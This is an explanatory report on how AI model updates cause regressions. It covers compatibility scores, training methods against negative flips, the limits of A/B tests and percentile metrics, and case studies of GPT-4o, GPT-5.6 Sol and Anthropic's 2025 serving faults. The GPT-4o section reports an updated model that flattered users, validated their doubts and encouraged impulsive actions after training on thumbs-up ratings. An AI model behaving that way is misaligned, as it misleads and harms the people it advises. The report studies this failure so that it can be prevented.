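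Bansal and colleagues doubt that teaching users what has changed is practical when updates are frequent, because it takes up users' time and the changes often can't be summarised in terms a person can follow. With many classifiers, high confidence doesn't reliably go with correct answers, which limits how much it helps to show the model's confidence next to each answer.

### A compatibility score and a penalty for new errors

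To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

This is the share of questions the old model answered correctly that the updated model also answers correctly. If the old model got 700 questions right and the updated model gets 70 of those wrong, the update scores 90%.

Only the answers that a user relies on matter to that user. The researchers call an update locally compatible if it keeps every correct answer that a particular person trusted, and globally compatible if it keeps every correct answer. A vendor with many users can't track what each of them trusts, so it has to aim for global compatibility. The global compatibility score therefore has the same weakness as average accuracy, because a score of 95% can hide the loss of every correct answer that one customer relied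 on.

The researchers then simulated updates by training two types of simple classifier, first on 200 examples and later on 5,000, to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die, and whether a borrower would fail to repay. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not. The larger training set raised this figure for both types of classifier on all three tasks, but the updated classifiers got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the earlier ones had gotten right. The 60% loss occurred in one of the two classifiers for hospital deaths, even though its area under the curve rose from 0.68 to 0.77.

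A loss of 60% may partly reflect a shift in the cut-off between "yes" and "no", which affects the compatibility score but not the area under the curve. A 25-fold increase in training data is also a bigger change than most updates.

Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such losses. It minimises a loss L, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, and the old version appears nowhere in it. Bansal and colleagues add a term that they call dissonance:

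new loss = L + λ × D, where D = L if the old version got the example right, and 0 otherwise

An error on an example the old version got right counts 1 + λ times as much as any other error. The developer chooses λ, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

As λ rose, compatibility at first improved with almost no loss of performance, but further gains reduced performance more and more. A developer can therefore probably avoid some of the incompatibility, but not all of it, with almost no loss of performance. Microsoft's page for *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the conference version of the study, describes the company's open-source library with these loss functions.

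Models that rank patients by risk need a different score, because clinicians care about who ranks near the top, and no prediction is right or wrong until someone picks a cut-off. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) proposes one that compares how the two versions order patients. It uses all pairs of patients in which one had the bad outcome and the other did not. Among the pairs that the old version ordered correctly, the score is the share that the new version also orders correctly.

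The score has a minimum that rises as either version gets better. If the old version orders 75% of the pairs correctly and the new one 80%, both must be right on at least 55% of them (75 + 80 − 100), so the score is at least 55/75, or about 73%. The paper also offers a loss term for raising the score further, but it leaves open how the score relates to clinicians' mental models and doesn't show that a higher score leads to better decisions at the bedside.

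### Software tuned to the old version

A program built on a model doesn't adapt to an update until somebody rewrites it. Its developer has usually tuned the prompt, the code that reads the model's answers, and the rules that act on those answers to the behaviour of one version, including its faults.

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a finance department that checks expense receipts for fraud. A model reads the characters on each receipt, and a separate program compares the company name with a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle" with zeros. If a new version of the model reads the zeros as the letter "o", the program receives "Google" and lets the receipt through.

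They simulated such an update by training the old version on a small, clean set of character images and the new version on five times as many images. In the larger set, a quarter of the labels in two easily confused pairs ("i" and "l", "o" and "0") were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit 0 and from 77% to 17% on the lower-case "l". It also fell from 79% to 21% on the capital "Z", even though the labels for that letter were correct.

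The program catches a fake name only if the model reads every character correctly, so

chance of missing a fake = 1 − (accuracy on first character × accuracy on second × ...)

This chance rose from 55% to 86% for "Nlke", a fake of Nike, and from 49% to 85% for "ZUP", a fake of 7up. Both versions were poor and the labelling errors were artificial, so the exact numbers don't matter much. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that a genuine improvement could cause the same failure. A model that favoured likely words would read "G00gle" as "Google", which would help with most text but make the list of fakes useless.

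Programs can also depend on a model's mistakes, because developers write code to catch the ones they know about. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend a second score, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. If that share is low, the update may break a program's error handling even if the new version makes few errors in total.

They also found that checking each type of answer separately isn't enough. They trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then updated it with a larger dataset in which many comedy reviews had the wrong label. When 40% to 47% of the comedy labels were wrong, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the lost answers, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. A developer who read through the lost answers could have noticed the drop on comedies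 without having thought to check them.

Software engineers usually guard against such breakage with regression tests, which rerun fixed inputs after every change and fail if an output is no longer correct. Ma and colleagues argue that this practice needs fundamental changes when the component is a language model that the vendor runs, for three reasons. First, developers who use a model already tolerate some wrong answers, so one new failure isn't enough to reject an update. Second, prompts are brittle, so a failed test may mean that the new version is worse or only that it needs a different prompt. Third, the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Vendors also schedule old models for withdrawal, so customers can't put off an update for long.

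### Positive-congruent training

Because customers can do little about negative flips, several research groups have tried to prevent them during training. Yan and colleagues use the term "positive-congruent training" for any method that reduces both the error rate and the negative flip rate. Reducing negative flips alone is not enough, since a vendor could eliminate them by copying the old model, which would not reduce the error rate.

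Yan and colleagues first tried a penalty of the same form as the one Bansal and colleagues proposed. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, they trained the same network design twice, and the penalty reduced the negative flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72% of all test images. On iNaturalist, another set of images, the rate rose from 7.77% to 11.07%. When Srivastava and colleagues tested the penalty on images with mislabelled cars and trucks, it improved accuracy and compatibility overall, though accuracy on the mislabelled categories often stayed below the average.

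Yan and colleagues then had the new network imitate the old one, in a method they call focal distillation. Distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. They add this to the ordinary loss for each training example:

(α + β if the old version was right, otherwise α) × distance between the two versions' outputs

One variant measures the distance as half the sum of squared differences between the two networks' scores for each category. With α = 1 and β = 5, the new network is trained to match the old one on every example, with six times as much weight on examples the old one got right. This variant reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

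Imitation had done worse than the simple penalty in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, probably because their old classifiers had learned from only 200 examples and weren't worth imitating. In this experiment, the old network was as accurate as the new one.

When the old and new versions were each an average of 16 networks, negative flips fell even further, to 1.70%, and accuracy improved too, because averaging cancels out many of the errors that come from a network's random starting point. But each prediction then takes about 16 times as much computing, which is too much for most large services.

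### Margin-preserving training

Focal distillation helped much less when the update added new categories. With 500 new categories, it reduced negative flips only from 8.05% to 7.37%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the effect of new categories on the margin. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest, and the margin is the correct category's lead over the highest-scoring alternative. Adding categories can reduce that lead because more alternatives may score highly. For example, a network that learns to recognise dogs may start to mistake some cats for dogs.

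The method has two parts. The first adds a constant k to the scores of all new categories during training. The network can then classify new categories correctly on weaker evidence, but for an old category it has to learn features strong enough to outscore the raised new ones. After training, the developer removes the constant, and the old categories keep their larger margins.

On its own, this makes the network worse at the new categories. The second part therefore applies focal distillation twice, so that the new network imitates both the old version and a separate network trained normally on all the categories. The developer has to train that extra network and find a good value for k, which was 1.5 for ImageNet and 4 for a smaller dataset.

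On ImageNet, the full method reduced negative flips from 9.15% to 6.09% of the images in old categories. The error rate over all categories barely changed, from 32.88% to 32.76%, but the error rate on old categories fell from 28.40% to 24.68%. Since half of the categories were new, the error rate on those must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. The method therefore helped people who used the old categories at the expense of those who wanted the update for the new ones.

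### The MUSCLE adapter

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applies distillation to language models. In its setting, a developer adapts a general model to one task, such as summarising conversations, by training an adapter, which is a small set of additional weights. When a new general model comes out, the developer has to train a new adapter, and the new model and adapter often fail on examples that the old pair handled well.

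MUSCLE adds another round of training, which starts from the new adapter and goes through the task's training texts token by token. The training pulls the adapter's probabilities towards those of the new task model where the adapter predicts the next token correctly, and towards those of the old task model where it doesn't. The developer can discard the old model afterwards, so the method doesn't make the product slower or more expensive to run.

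The largest improvement came in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Negative flips fell by 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. The relative negative flip rate, which adjusts for differences in accuracy, fell by only about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. By that measure, higher accuracy accounts for the rest of the reduction in negative flips.

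Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combines knowledge from both models. That is plausible, but the variants they compare in detail all learn from the old model, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain additional training alone would have produced.

The table compares the three methods. Negative flip rates are shares of all test items, except in the margin-preserving row, where they are shares of images in old categories.

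| Method | Update | Negative flips, ordinary training | Negative flips, with method | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Same network design, retrained | 6.44% | 2.35% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Focal distillation | Larger network | 4.89% | 2.92% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Focal distillation | Larger network, more data | 3.56% | 2.44% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
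| Margin-preserving | 500 categories added | 9.15% | 6.09% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| MUSCLE | Llama 1 to 2, language understanding | 10.27% | 6.10% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| MUSCLE | Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 5.88% | 4.17% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| MUSCLE | Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 2.01% | 1.97% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

These methods work best when the two versions are about equally good. When the new version is much better, they prevent fewer losses and can sacrifice a lot of accuracy. In the third row, ordinary training improved on the old network by 11.5 points and focal distillation by only 7.8. By the flip identity, focal distillation gave up more than four corrections for every loss it prevented. In the last row, the old model solved only 3.4% of the problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve.

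Only someone who can train the model can use these methods. MUSCLE also requires both models to divide text into tokens the same way, and Echterhoff and colleagues did not test it on updates that change this, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3. They also trained for one task at a time, so we can't tell from their results whether the method would work for a general chatbot.

### Sending risky requests back to the old version

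A vendor that keeps the old version running can also predict negative flips as requests come in and let the old version answer those requests. Sheng and Lu tested how well this could work, using five updates within model families and, as a boundary case, the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. They used six benchmarks, two each on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

The simplest warning sign is low model confidence, meaning that the new version assigns its own answer a low probability. Other signals compare the two versions. Likelihood drift, for example, is the average difference between the probabilities that the two versions assign to each token in an answer that one of them generated. A large difference means that the update has changed how the model handles that request. Sheng and Lu tested whether adding each signal improved on predictions made from the new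 version's confidence alone.

No signal was best everywhere. Other signals rarely did better than confidence on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, signals that compared the versions often helped, perhaps because a model can write a program confidently and still get one line wrong. Even on these tasks, a signal that helped with one update could make predictions worse for another. Combining signals rarely improved on the best single one.

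Predictions were much worse under realistic conditions. Sheng and Lu first looked only at questions that the old version had answered correctly, which a vendor can't identify in real use. On MMLU-Pro, a ranking based on the new version's confidence rated a random lost answer as riskier than a random kept one 82% to 85% of the time. Across all questions, this fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Low confidence also flags questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those back to the old version doesn't help.

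They then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version, using signals that compared the two versions. We can reconstruct the approximate numbers of answers from their percentages:

| Update | Test | Negative flips | Repaired | Correct new answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Programming (HumanEval) | 17 | 5 | 2 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Programming (MBPP) | 26 | 8 | 8 | 0.0 |
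| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Mathematics (GSM8K) | 45 | 12 | 16 | −0.3 |

The only clear success was three more correct answers out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a vendor that had to choose in advance would probably do worse. In the Qwen case, plain confidence would have caught 18 of the 45 flips.

Falling back to the old model is difficult because a good update corrects more answers than it loses. Qwen 2.5 gained about 166 answers on the mathematics test and lost 45. Sending requests back at random would break nearly four answers for each one it repaired, so a signal has to be accurate enough to repair more answers than it breaks. The vendor also has to pay to run two models. Most of these signals require access to the model's internal values, so customers of a closed model can't use them themselves.

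### Does compatibility preserve old mistakes?

The compatibility score counts only answers that the old version got right, so a new version could correct every old mistake and still score 100%. The score itself therefore avoids the objection that compatibility ties new models to the mistakes of old ones and slows down progress.

The training methods are more open to the objection. Focal distillation trains the new network to imitate the old one's errors as well as its successes. When Yan and colleagues restricted the imitation to examples the old network had got right, the negative flip rate was 5.25%, compared with 2.75% when they also gave the other examples some weight. MUSCLE likewise trains the new adapter to imitate the old model wherever the adapter fails, whether or not the old model was right.

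Echterhoff and colleagues argue that if neither version can answer a question, the new one should at least fail in the way users expect, because users may have found ways to cope with the old mistake. This makes sense for a formatting quirk, but much less for a prejudiced judgement. They acknowledge that their method could carry over biases from the old model, a risk they did not investigate.

The worry about progress is justified for large upgrades. For example, most users of the network that lost a third of its improvement under focal distillation would presumably have preferred the full 11.5 points, even with some relearning. Srivastava and colleagues also accept that losing compatibility can be the right choice, for instance when the lost answers concern rare, low-stakes inputs. The worry is less justified for small, frequent updates. These bring users little benefit in return for relearning,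 and the training methods also work best on them.

Even a successful method doesn't guarantee protection for any particular user. Yan and colleagues found that focal distillation prevented negative flips about equally often on images the networks classified with high or low confidence, so the remaining losses weren't confined to borderline cases. If a vendor reduces its negative flip rate from 6% to 2%, the doctor's older patients could still be in the 2%. To find out, the vendor would have to test the new version on the kinds of cases where she relies on it.

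## What pre-release tests and A/B tests leave out

A vendor can count negative flips on a fixed set of questions because it can put every question to both versions. In an A/B test, each user gets only one version, so the vendor can't tell whether someone who is unhappy with the new version would have been happy with the old one. The test gives a good estimate of the update's average effect, but it can't show how many users the update harmed.

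### Bounds on the share of users harmed

Suppose 70% of users approve of the old version and 72% of those who get the new one approve of it, in a test so large that sampling noise hardly matters. Users fall into the same four groups as test questions, and those who would approve only of the old version are the users harmed. But the test reveals only the two approval rates, not the size of each group, and very different populations fit those rates:

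| Users who would approve of | No harm | Unrelated reactions | Most harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 70% | 50.4% | 42% |
| Only the old version (harmed) | 0% | 19.6% | 28% |
| Only the new version (helped) | 2% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Neither version | 28% | 8.4% | 0% |

With a success rate of p0 for the old version and p1 for the new one, the general rule is

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

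As with negative flips, the share harmed is at most the new version's failure rate, 1 − p1, and at least any net fall in the success rate. It also can't exceed p0, because only people who would have succeeded with the old version can be harmed. If the success rate is 70% with the old version and 72% with the new one, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 28%.

Testing more users makes the 70% and the 72% more precise but doesn't narrow this range. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that every value between the two limits is compatible with the data, however much data there is. The exact share can be calculated only in special cases. For example, if everyone succeeds with the old version, every failure with the new one must be a loss. Kallus concludes that an average effect of zero doesn't justify calling a change harmless.

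The rule assumes that each user's reaction to each version is fixed in advance, but luck affects any single conversation, just as it affects a single answer to a test question. Defining harm as a lower chance of a good conversation removes that luck, but the averages then reveal even less. For example, approval could rise from 70% to 72% while nearly 98% of users became very slightly less likely to have a good conversation, if the remaining 2% or so went from never being satisfied to always being satisfied.

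Vendors sometimes show a person one answer from each version and ask which is better. This comparison measures how many people prefer the old answer, but only for a single answer on first reading.

### Narrowing the range with user characteristics

A vendor can narrow the range if it knows something about its users. Kallus applies the rule separately to each type of user and then averages the results. In this invented example, the overall approval rates are still 70% and 72%:

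| Type of user | Share of users | Approve of old | Approve of new | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 80% | 80% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Long coding sessions | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| All users | 100% | 70% | 72% | 2% | 18% |

The range shrinks from 0–28% to 2–18%. The lower limit rises because approval among the coders fell by 10 points, so the update harmed at least a tenth of them, or 2% of all users. The upper limit drops because only 30% of the coders liked the old version, so the update could have harmed at most 30% of them.

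However, when users are split into many small groups, approval will drop in some groups by chance, and adding up those drops would produce a lower limit above zero even for a harmless update. Kallus's method avoids this by using one part of the data to predict which kinds of user lose and another part to measure how much they lose.

Kallus tried the method on data from a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from private firms. On average, people were slightly more likely to find a job within six months with public counselling than with private, so a government might reasonably have switched everyone to the public programme. The lower limit on the share harmed by that switch was zero when the analysis ignored personal characteristics, but above zero when it included them, even after allowing for sampling error.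 Some people would therefore have found work under the private programme and not under the public one. The characteristics didn't predict employment very well and only somewhat narrowed the range of possible values for the share harmed. A vendor that knows little about its users should expect similarly modest results.

Even a narrow range doesn't show which people were harmed. It also applies only to the kinds of people who took part in the test. Kallus notes that the test may not record the effect that matters. OpenAI had this last problem with GPT-4o.

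### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of feedback from users, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person between conversations) and fresher data. OpenAI said each had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

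One of the changes was to the model's reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

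OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and chose to launch the update.

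The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

One of two separate faults that let the update through was that OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The offline scores therefore could not reflect sycophancy, though a suitable test could have fixed that.

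The other fault was that OpenAI treated users' immediate approval as evidence that they had benefited. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls the plan brave, then regret quitting a month later. The A/B test may have measured approval accurately, in which case testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The bounds in the earlier example don't cover this harm either. At most 28% of people could have lost an answer they approved of, but a larger share could have approved of an answer that was bad for them.

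Training and testing also relied partly on the same kind of evidence. If ratings help shape the model, good ratings in an A/B test may show only that the model learned to get good ratings. An independent check would need to measure an outcome that training did not directly reward.

OpenAI says it should have paid more attention to the testers' doubts, but they were vague, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If that happens with most updates, blocking a launch every time would stop many good ones. A more practical response to "slightly off" would be to delay the launch for a few days while the testers work out what is bothering them and somebody builds a test for it.

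OpenAI promised to add the missing sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good. This rule keeps user approval from automatically outweighing other evidence. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. Volunteers can explain their reactions, which users can't do with a thumbs-down, though people who sign up for early versions are unlikely to be typical users. OpenAI also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

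The rollback removed the new version but didn't prove that the problem was gone, because the restored version had also gone through a release process without a sycophancy test. OpenAI described the restored version's answers as "more balanced" but gave no measurements comparing the two versions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the users in the tail

An average can also hide an increase in how quickly users go through their usage allowances. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and presented it as efficient, but some Codex subscribers soon found that their five-hour and weekly allowances ran out much faster than before.

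In *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber reported that a fix of about 40 lines of code with Sol had used around 15% of the five-hour allowance. After the subscriber went back to GPT-5.5, tasks that used to take 4–5% of the allowance took 9–12%. If those tasks were similar, the new weights can't have been the whole cause, because usage rose on GPT-5.5 too. In another post, *As a long time pro user if OpenAI doesn't fix this usage*, a customer paying $200 a month said their weekly allowance lasted two or three days.

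The most detailed figures come from one very heavy user, the software developer Schmalbach. His *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5* compares two 14-day periods in his own logs, both at the "xhigh" effort setting. He averaged 7.30 million tokens per session over 1,667 sessions with GPT-5.5, and 16.45 million over 1,715 sessions with Sol, or 2.25 times as many. The sessions involved different work, so harder tasks may explain part of the increase. The averages also don't show whether most sessions doubled or a few grew much larger.

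Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, the "Tibo" who had written up the Codex investigation of 2025, announced a series of changes. On 12 July, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he temporarily removed the five-hour limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers and said that OpenAI was making Sol more efficient. Latent Space's *Codex usage up >10x in 6 months to 7M users* (2026) lists the main fixes:

- OpenAI made the model cheaper to run, which gave subscribers about 10% more usage.
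- It reduced the context limit, the amount of text that the model can take into account at once, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000.
- It corrected overactive multi-agent behaviour at the "high" and "xhigh" effort settings, where the model hands parts of a task to additional copies of itself.
- It reversed an experiment with reasoning effort.

The last of these probably saved no tokens. According to Android Authority, the experiment had briefly reduced the model's reasoning, so ending it would, if anything, have increased usage. The 10% gain was also small compared with an increase like Schmalbach's. The lower context limit was a return to an earlier value, but anyone who had benefited from the extra room lost it.

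According to Xu and Wu, Sottiaux said on 29 July that before the launch the team had concentrated on average and median usage and had missed cases in the long tail, the minority of users or sessions with substantially higher usage.

### Why a median is blind to a tail

The median is the usage of the middle user when all users are ranked by usage, so everyone above that user could use ten times as much without changing it. Analysts often choose the median because a few extreme values can't distort it. The mean does respond to extreme values, but small decreases for many users can cancel out a large increase for a few.

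Suppose 100 people each use 10 units a week. After an update, 94 of them use 9 units and the other 6 use 24. The median falls from 10 to 9 and the mean falls from 10 to 9.9. By either measure the model looks slightly more efficient, yet six people now use up their allowance more than twice as fast. The 95th percentile, the level that 95% of users don't exceed, rises from 10 to 24. Latent Space reports that Codex had about 7 million users by 13 July, so a regression affecting only 1% of them would have affected about 70,000 people.

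Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT-5.5 and Sol shows how far these measures can diverge in practice. They recorded the number of tokens each request used, counting both the prompt and the answer:

| Test | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 824 to 702 (−15%) | 1,087 to 954 (−12%) | 2,767 to 2,244 (−19%) |
| Mathematics | 3,684 to 3,527 (−4%) | 4,150 to 4,211 (+1%) | 8,751 to 9,128 (+4%) |
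| Instructions | 992 to 1,118 (+13%) | 1,357 to 1,847 (+36%) | 3,339 to 5,613 (+68%) |

Sol used fewer tokens on knowledge questions by every measure. On instruction-following prompts, token use rose about five times as much at the 95th percentile as at the median. A team that looked only at medians would have seen two decreases and one modest increase. These tests used single requests at medium effort, so they don't measure how much usage rose in real Codex sessions.

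A coding session can magnify the differences. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how Codex works through a task in a loop: the model reads a file or runs a test, receives the result and decides what to do next. A task may take 30 requests, and the model has to take the earlier conversation into account each time. Caching reduces the repeated computation by reusing results for text the model has already processed. A context limit of 372,000 tokens lets each request carry up to 37% more text than a limit of 272,000, but this only matters in sessions long enough to exceed the lower limit.

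The multi-agent fault likewise affected only people who chose the higher effort settings. Two of the causes that OpenAI corrected therefore probably affected heavy users most and barely changed a typical user's sessions. Latent Space summarises an investigation by a developer, who also blamed long contexts, additional agents and a faster mode of the product.

OpenAI published its account of Sol's efficiency on the same day as Sottiaux's statement. In it, OpenAI reported that better low-level code had cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, but didn't mention the users whose usage had risen. The saving is compatible with the rise in usage. It makes each token cheaper for OpenAI to produce, but a subscriber whose sessions need twice as many tokens is still worse off unless OpenAI raises the allowance to match.

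### What fuller tests would show

Reporting the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles alongside the mean and median would reveal a problem like Sol's if the test included enough heavy users. With 1,000 people on each version, only 10 lie above the 99th percentile, so that figure is very noisy. A vendor can recruit extra heavy users and give each one less weight when calculating overall results.

Percentiles don't show how an update affected each person. If it halved one person's usage and doubled another's, the two could swap places in the distribution without changing any percentile. The bounds on harm are more informative, especially if the vendor picks an outcome that matters to people in the tail, such as whether they stayed within their weekly allowance. If 98% of users stayed within it with the old version and 93% with the new one, the update pushed between 5% and 7% of users over the limit.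 This range is much narrower than 0–28% because few people exceed their allowance with the new version.

Breaking down results by type of user can show which users the update made worse off. For Sol, it would have been useful to group users by effort setting, typical session length and subscription plan. For other updates, how long people have used the product may matter. The vendor should group users by what they did before the trial. If it groups them by usage during the trial, people whose usage rose because of the update will move into the heavy-use group, and the groups on the two versions will no longer be comparable.

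Some effects take longer to appear than a short trial allows. The harm from bad advice may emerge after weeks, while the disruption of relearning a model's weak spots may fade, as it did for the workers in the Marvin game. Kallus gives the example of measuring whether a user is still a customer in the next quarter. For many products, that would be a better measure than a thumbs-up, but it might not have caught sycophancy, because people may keep returning to a model that flatters them. For advice, a vendor could ask people a month later how things turned out, or have experts judge conversations without knowing which version produced them. Both are slow and expensive, so they make more sense for updates that change a model's personality than for every small fix.

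Long conversations need their own tests because small error rates add up over many replies. If a model has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in each reply, and the mistakes are independent, 39% of 50-reply conversations will contain at least one. If the chance rises to 2%, 64% will. A test of single prompts might easily miss that one-point increase, even though it would put a serious mistake in about another quarter of these conversations.

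Such conversations are hard to compare because the two versions give different first replies, and the user then responds differently. A vendor can give both versions the same recorded conversation and compare only their next replies, which is fair but doesn't show how each version handles its own earlier mistakes. Alternatively, another model can play the user from start to finish, so that each version continues from its own earlier replies, but the simulated user adds noise and may be more patient than a real one.

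## Faults that reach only part of the traffic

Some regressions come from faults that nobody meant to release and that affect only certain requests, such as those that reach one group of servers. An average over all requests then mixes a few much worse results with many unchanged ones. If nothing changes outside the affected part,

change in the average = affected share × change within the affected share

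Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and lowers the share of good answers among them by 30 points, from 70% to 40%. The overall average falls by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points, from 70% to 69.76%. To detect a fall from p0 to p1 at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, a vendor needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

requests per version. Here n is about 570,000, assuming that the two versions receive different requests. The difference is squared, so a fault that affects half as many requests takes about four times as much data to detect. If the same fault affected 16% of requests, the average would fall by 4.8 points and about 1,500 requests per version would be enough.

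The vendor needs far less data if it can tell which requests the fault affected. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 70% one takes only about 40 affected and 40 unaffected requests, and a sample of 5,000 would contain about 40 affected ones. Recording which server handled each request can therefore reduce the data needed by more than a factor of 100.

Like the average, an offline evaluation can hide this kind of fault. If a vendor sent 1,000 test questions by the same route as ordinary traffic, about eight would encounter the fault, and the score would drop by only two or three correct answers. The score would not drop at all if the vendor sent the questions straight to a healthy server.

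### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

The 0.8% comes from a real case, but the 30 points are invented. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming context window of one million tokens. These requests, at first about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 traffic, got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

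The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same person's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each and 800 of those requests (0.8%) go wrong. If each request were misrouted independently, about 55% of people would get at least one bad answer, but fewer than 1% would get four or more. If routing were perfectly sticky, eight people would get only bad answers and the other 992 would be unaffected. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, those eight people lose the full 30 points, so they would be right to say that the product had become much worse.

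Anthropic's real routing was between these extremes. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic did not publish how many misrouted messages each of them had, so the 30% could include people who got a single poor answer and people who got poor answers all week.

Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services were much less exposed. On Amazon Bedrock the fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004% of requests. The Claude Code figure is for users and these two are for requests, so they aren't directly comparable. But a company using Claude through Google could accurately report no decline in the same week that a Claude Code user found the model hard to work with.

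The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It was easier to recognise than the others because a reader could tell from one stray Thai word, without statistics, that something was wrong. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

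The third fault was in token selection. Claude picks each token from a list of the most likely ones, whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 99%. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these tokens quickly, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token.

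In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, in which parts of the program calculated with different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. The workaround also hid the compiler bug. On 26 August 2025 they removed it, believing that they had fixed the cause of the related problem, and this exposed the compiler bug. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic undid the change on all three models. Engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, so undoing the change there was a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

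The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on which operations ran before it or whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. One good answer to a user's prompt therefore did not disprove the user's complaint.

### Why Anthropic found these faults late

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline. One reason the company gives, which is unrelated to dilution, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). If Claude writes a faulty line of code and corrects it after the program returns an error, a test that scores only the final program records a success, even though the user waited longer and used more tokens.

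Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. When someone complained on a public forum without submitting the conversation, the engineers had a description of the problem but no example to examine. These limits protect all users, and most would presumably want to keep them.

The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change, because it had no clear way to match user reports to recent infrastructure changes.

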